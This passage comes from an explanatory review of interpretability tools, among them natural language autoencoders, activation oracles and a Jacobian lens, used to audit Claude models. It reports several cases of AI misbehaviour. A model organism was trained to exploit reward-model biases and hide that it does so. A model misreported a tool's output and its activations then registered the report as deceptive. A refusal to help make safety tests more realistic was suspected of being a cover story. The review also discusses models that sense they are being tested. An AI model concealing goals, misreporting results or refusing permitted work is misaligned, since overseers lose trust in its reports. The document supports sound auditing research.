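Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that descriptions can do more than identify an activation. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the model's activation:

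$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z)}{\lVert \hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z) \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the attempts produced the intended kind of ending, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common.

Alternatively, the added vector may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse", since the edited description contained that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting vector at one token of the instructions. The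 model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Changing "reward" to "penalty" does not directly promote any number, so the vector must have affected something that the model used to choose its answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model could respond to such an instruction even if its original state was not a belief. The experiment was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the original behaviour did not seem to occur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

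Šekrst and Geld's point about the training criterion still holds, because the model's behaviour supported the descriptions in both experiments, and reconstruction alone would not have. But they also see a use for the method. A researcher could edit one claim in a description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the reconstruction provides no support for that claim. If it changes, she can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and test whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. This would take an experiment for every claim, much like testing a probe.

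It would be hardest to do for claims about beliefs. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens of each response and checked whether any mentioned a test. This measure rose when they pushed the activations towards a state associated with testing, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. Some state therefore differs between tests and ordinary use, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, it might represent only how artificial a prompt looks.

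The measure is also uncalibrated. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested, and checking more tokens would tend to raise the figure. In one test, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it openly.

### Words a model is ready to say

A verbalizer might also fail because some states cannot be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that might be unable to describe its own hidden trigger, even though other tools can detect it. Similarly, people recognise faces easily but can't report how they do it.

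Global workspace theory is one account of this difference in people. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and a person can report only the few results that enter a shared workspace and become available to the other processes. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others developed a neuronal version of the theory, in which one interpretation of an input suddenly wins and spreads through the brain.

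*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for something similar in Claude. Its main tool is the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it converts an activation in a middle layer into scores for words, but it first corrects for the way later layers transform the activation. The researchers make a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and calculate how the final vectors change at that position and later ones. They average the results over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

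$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t'$ is $t$ or any later position, $W_U$ is the model's output table, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A word scores highly if activations like this one tend to make the model produce it, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging over contexts matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons that have little to do with the word.

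The lens can detect words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

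Each word in the vocabulary has its own lens vector. The researchers define the J-space as all positively weighted sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. In the layers they tested, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what the same number of random vectors could. By this measure, most of the activity lies outside the space of words the model is ready to output.

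### What the model can do without these words

Much of the model's ordinary processing does not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while it read a question. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The model seems to have used different sources of information to answer questions about the language and to write in it.

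They then removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its speech. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Its accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken step, like the one about the spider, fell to near zero in the most severe version of the test. It became much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

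Mathematics problems showed the same pattern. Losing the lens vectors hurt the model's performance much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that it could store intermediate results in the text when it could no longer hold them in the J-space.

The comparison with the brain is only partial. Gurnee and colleagues found something like the sudden change in Dehaene and Naccache's theory. They blended the starting vectors of two country names and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation reflected the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other. However, a language model has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate processors, and information passes through its layers once for each token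 without looping back.

### Whether language must miss most of the processing

The J-space is small partly because the researchers allow only a few lens vectors at a time. They based this limit on how many seemed to be meaningfully active, but describe it as somewhat arbitrary. There are more lens vectors than dimensions in the activations, so enough of them together might account for nearly all of the activity. This is one reason the small size of the J-space does not show that descriptions in language must miss most of what a model does.

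The lens is also limited to concepts that the model can express in a single token, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it. A component's share of the variation is a poor measure of its importance, since the J-space component of a concept influenced the model's answers far more than the much larger remainder did.

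What a system can say about itself also differs from what someone else can say about it. English speakers say "big red ball", not "red big ball". Most could not state the rule, but a linguist can explain it in a sentence. Something similar happened when Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width. The lens showed no numbers while the model was deciding where to break the line, and swapping the vectors for numbers made no difference. But the model needed to know that the lines were about 46 characters long, which the researchers could easily put into words. When they asked the model for the length, the number appeared in the lens and the model reported it.

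A verbalizer receives the whole activation, so it can learn to describe parts that would be missing from the original model's own reports. NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 10% for the J-space. The two figures come from different measures and partly different models, but the gap suggests that text can carry information about activity outside the J-space.

An NLA's FVE of 60–80% measures how much of the activity the reconstructor can recover from the description with the help of its own weights, not how much the description puts into words. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's earlier layers. Given the description "a Spanish news story", it may automatically produce much of the activity that Spanish news stories usually cause, including processing that the description never mentions. An auditor who reads the same description learns only that the text is a Spanish news story,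 and a human reader will usually recover much less of the activity than the reconstructor does.

Some things are also hard to learn from any description of a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs do not reveal how representations are arranged in space, how they combine across layers or what algorithm the model uses. An NLA might describe an activation as representing Monday without showing that the model's representations of the days of the week form a circle. A researcher could describe the circle in a sentence, but only after comparing the activations for different days.

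## Several methods applied to the same model

Applying a second method to the same model can show what the first one missed, especially if someone has trained the model to have a secret and can check whether each method reveals it.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several methods on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its replies. This version of Haiku does whatever it believes a reward model would score highly, even when that is bad for the user.

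In training, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

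The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original study. It could question the model and test its own hypotheses. Across runs, the researchers also gave it different combinations of a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a search of the training data. They trained both autoencoders at the same layer, just before the middle of the model, on general text that did not include the invented documents.

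To win, an agent had to report the root cause, which was that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against a rubric. Two of the researchers had adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched their own on 22 reports. They had also changed an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This change seems fair, but it probably helped agents with interpretability tools more than agents that could only search.

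According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents without training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, which included a reference to the added chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

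The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for reward-model bias. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful one may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data.

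Searching the data directly worked well when agents had only the first-stage documents. They often searched for "reward model", found the fictional study almost at once and gained nothing from the NLA. Agents that could search the data from both stages did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem came from the later stage and mostly looked there. An NLA helped these agents find the root cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits agents found.

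The grader knew the right answer, but a real auditor would not. If she ran the agent ten times with an NLA and no training data, she could expect one or two correct reports and would need another way to identify them.

The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already held some information about the fictional study. It might have detected only chocolate in the activation and added the connection to reward models from its weights.

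### The choice of layer

Results from a later layer provide some evidence against this explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned its specific biases but never the reward models that connected them. These NLAs presumably started from copies of the same trained model, so their verbalizers should also have added the connection if it came only from memory. Lindsey and colleagues had also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers. Perhaps the model uses the general idea in early layers and passes only the specific bias forward.

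An auditor with only the later NLA would have had a list of odd habits and no sign that anything was missing. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 could have the same problem, because it also reads a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The important layer may be different in that model, but nobody would know without trying other layers.

The layer also affects whether interventions work. In the rhyming experiment, the researchers replaced the entire activation with one reconstructed from the edited description about a mouse. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

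Researchers can reduce the problem by reading several layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment, using activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick the last one. Reading every layer would take a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already find it impractical to run an NLA at even one layer over a whole transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

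### A misreported tool result

Researchers audited Opus 4.6 before its release, without having planted a secret in it. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491.

The 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's safety and abilities, describes an investigation that used two methods. Researchers first found active dictionary features related to software bugs and deception, and suspected that the model was lying. They then computed an attribution graph, a map of estimated causal influence among features. The graph showed two competing sources for the answer. The tool's output activated a feature for "ends in 92". An answer that the model had worked out while reading the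 question, before it used the tool, activated a feature for "ends in 91" and had more influence.

The graph therefore suggested that the model had not planned to deceive anyone. But features for deception became active after the model wrote 491, and a verbalizer applied there described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response". When the researchers had the model write the user's next turn, it wrote questions such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the model had relied on its earlier answer and then registered that its report was misleading.

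Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a different order of events. In their account, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was using a stored answer, and the researchers then tested this idea with the attribution graph. In the system card, dictionary features raised the suspicion, the researchers tested it with the graph, and they used the verbalizer afterwards. Both accounts may be accurate if the researchers returned to the case later. But if they already knew what the graph showed when they read the descriptions, the case is weaker evidence that an NLA can predict such a result.

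The graph also needs testing because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, researchers compute such graphs with a substitute network that imitates the original. A graph therefore remains a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model. The paper uses an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as a benchmark. They asked Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from the substitute, but the original model produced the answer, so a misleading graph would probably have failed this test. Anthropic's account of the tool result does not mention a similar swap.

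### English prompts and Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in other languages. In one case, a distressed user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian from the word "next", well before "vodka", and a dictionary feature for Russia became active at the same word. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

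The researchers then searched the verbalizer's descriptions of five conversations, each of which ended in a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

The model had settled on a language with almost no evidence, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the users' prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Training a model without them would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

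The verbalizer mainly contributed an idea that nobody had thought to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have known what to ask if they had used a method that requires a question. The dictionary feature supported the idea, changing the prompt ruled out the most obvious cue, and the training data revealed a likely cause without anyone having to interpret an activation.

Other conclusions in the system card depend on not finding something. Opus 4.6 refused to help a user make safety tests more realistic. Its stated reason, that this would undermine the tests, made little sense, and Anthropic's researchers wondered whether it was a cover story. The only concealment features they found where the model gave its reasons were already active on the user's request. The verbalizer's output also indicated that the model classified the request as harmful. This is reasonable evidence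 about how the model classified the request, but an incomplete dictionary could easily lack a feature for making excuses.

### Tests by other groups

Anthropic built and tested these tools on its own models. Other researchers have had more mixed results, particularly with activation oracles. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported strong results, including on models trained to conceal information.

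*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a 2026 post from the MATS research training programme, describes tests of the released oracles on ordinary Qwen models. Nearly half of the answers in one test were too vague to be useful, such as one describing the model as "uncertain about its calculations". Others were wrong in strange ways. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, one answer was that the model was thinking about eggs laid by hens. When the researchers asked what number the model was about to write, the oracle kept giving the same few numbers, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

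Oracles can also appear to report a model's reasoning when they are only recovering nearby words. In about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples, the task was to identify words before or after a position. To control for this, the researchers compared identically worded stretches of reasoning about a complete puzzle and about one that lacked a necessary fact. In 53 of 54 comparisons, the oracle gave the same answer for both puzzles when asked whether information was missing.

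In another test, the oracle had to detect when a hint about the user's preference had changed the model's answer. It ranked affected responses above unaffected ones about 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe reached 77% on the same activations, but the researchers tested it on its training examples, so this figure is probably too high. The comparison suggests that the oracle missed some information in the activations, but it doesn't show how much.

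The oracles did better at some tasks. When the researchers pushed a model towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the push even when it was too weak for another language model to find any difference in the text. The researchers suggest that models trained to keep secrets may contain a similar constant push, which would explain why oracles had done well on them. They attribute the oracles' weaker results on other tasks more to training than to any fundamental limit.

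Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) were more positive about the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They added and subtracted activations, as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". At the best position, the NLAs' descriptions named the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one.

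They also used the secret-word game in which Bersia and Gaintseva had found blind spots. For each secret word, they subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA built for the original. The NLA's descriptions revealed the word for most of the trained models. Bersia and Gaintseva's best oracle had also been trained on the original model, so both results support using a reader trained on a model without the secret, but auditors will not always have such a model.

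Blasi Núñez and colleagues' word tests count a description as a success if it contains the right word, however many false claims surround it. Their results can therefore be consistent with those of Lek and colleagues, who found that the text contradicted or failed to support most claims in these NLAs' descriptions. An auditor who didn't already know the right word would have to pick it out from among the false claims. On a harder task, detecting models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, the NLAs did better than a method that looked only at the models' outputs but worse than the best specialised methods.

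### What counts as one method

One method can easily be said to do everything if several methods bundled together count as one. The auditing agent could already be called a single method, since it takes in a model and returns a report. If a method's input can be unrestricted access to a model and its output can be any report, then everything a research team does counts as one method.

The claim is only interesting if we fix the type of input, the type of question and the type of output beforehand.

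| Method | Input | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation | Does it have one chosen property? | A score |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | Which dictionary entries are active? | A list of strengths |
| NLA | An activation | What does it contain? | A short description |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations | Any question in ordinary words | An answer in words |
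| Attribution graph | A run of the model on one prompt | Which features influenced the output? | A map of influences |

By this standard, running NLAs on every layer is still one method, even though they must be trained separately for each layer, so having to choose a layer is a practical limit. Adding an attribution graph makes two methods, because the graph has a different input and is used to answer a different question.

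### A general reader of activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a general activation language model, which could meet this standard. Its reader would learn from many tasks at once, including describing activations, answering questions about them and predicting the results of interventions. Its writer would turn a description into a probe or a vector for changing behaviour. Researchers could then ask what a model represents at some word, which earlier words contributed and what changing the activations would do, without running the experiments.

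A reader like this would not need a new probe for every property or a fixed dictionary, and it could use information that linear methods miss. It might also learn which information a system uses. In the example of the two smoke detectors, a reader trained on the results of experiments in one building could learn which function that building used and give the answer for a new recording.

*I sort of think of activation oracles as “chain of thought monitoring, but for activations”* gives a reason to expect activation oracles to work. If a model solves many different problems with general-purpose reasoning, that reasoning should have a general structure, which neural networks are good at learning. According to the post, an oracle probably won't capture everything.

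The evidence so far is modest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into activation oracles with some extra training. These did better than oracles trained from an ordinary copy of the model, so some skill at reading activations had carried over. But more NLA training did not consistently improve them. Oracles first trained to reproduce the words before an activation often did about as well and took less compute to train. After two or three million examples of this initial training, though, in one test they tried to repeat the preceding words instead of answering the question.

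### The case for combining methods

A general reader would still depend on other methods during training, because someone has to run interventions to find out which predictions about them are correct. There may be no experiment that shows what a state means, so it is unclear what the reader would learn this from.

A general reader's answers would also need checking. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good check must not depend on the explanation being tested, as in the Dallas experiment, and they observe that another method supported the findings in all the NLA case studies. If interventions confirmed 99% of a large sample of answers, researchers could reasonably trust the rest for many purposes, just as scientists do not recheck a thermometer every time they use it. But that accuracy would not reassure an auditor looking for a rare hidden aim, because the errors might all concern one subject,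 like the secret word that an oracle had learned to ignore.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) uses GPT-2 small to show how methods can correct one another. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Munigety swapped activations between runs and found the same attention heads as earlier researchers. A sparse autoencoder then produced features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of these features weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but the model was still right 98% of the time with fifteen removed at once. From the autoencoder alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model needed these features.

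Rewording the prompts barely changed the effect of the most important attention head. The features still responded to their names, but removing the features had much less effect than before, and someone who only watched when they were active would not have noticed this change. Each method added something that the others had missed, though the study covers only one small model and one simple task.

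Barez and colleagues suggest a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's internal mechanisms, whichever method produced them. Researchers could then compare methods more easily without having to choose one.

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss a hidden aim 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but if they always fail together, both will miss it 20% of the time. Dictionaries and verbalizers read the same activations, so they may miss some of the same things, while a search of the training data misses different ones. In the hidden-objective audit, the sparse autoencoder and the later NLA both found specific habits but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who had only those two methods might have taken their agreement to mean there was nothing more to find.
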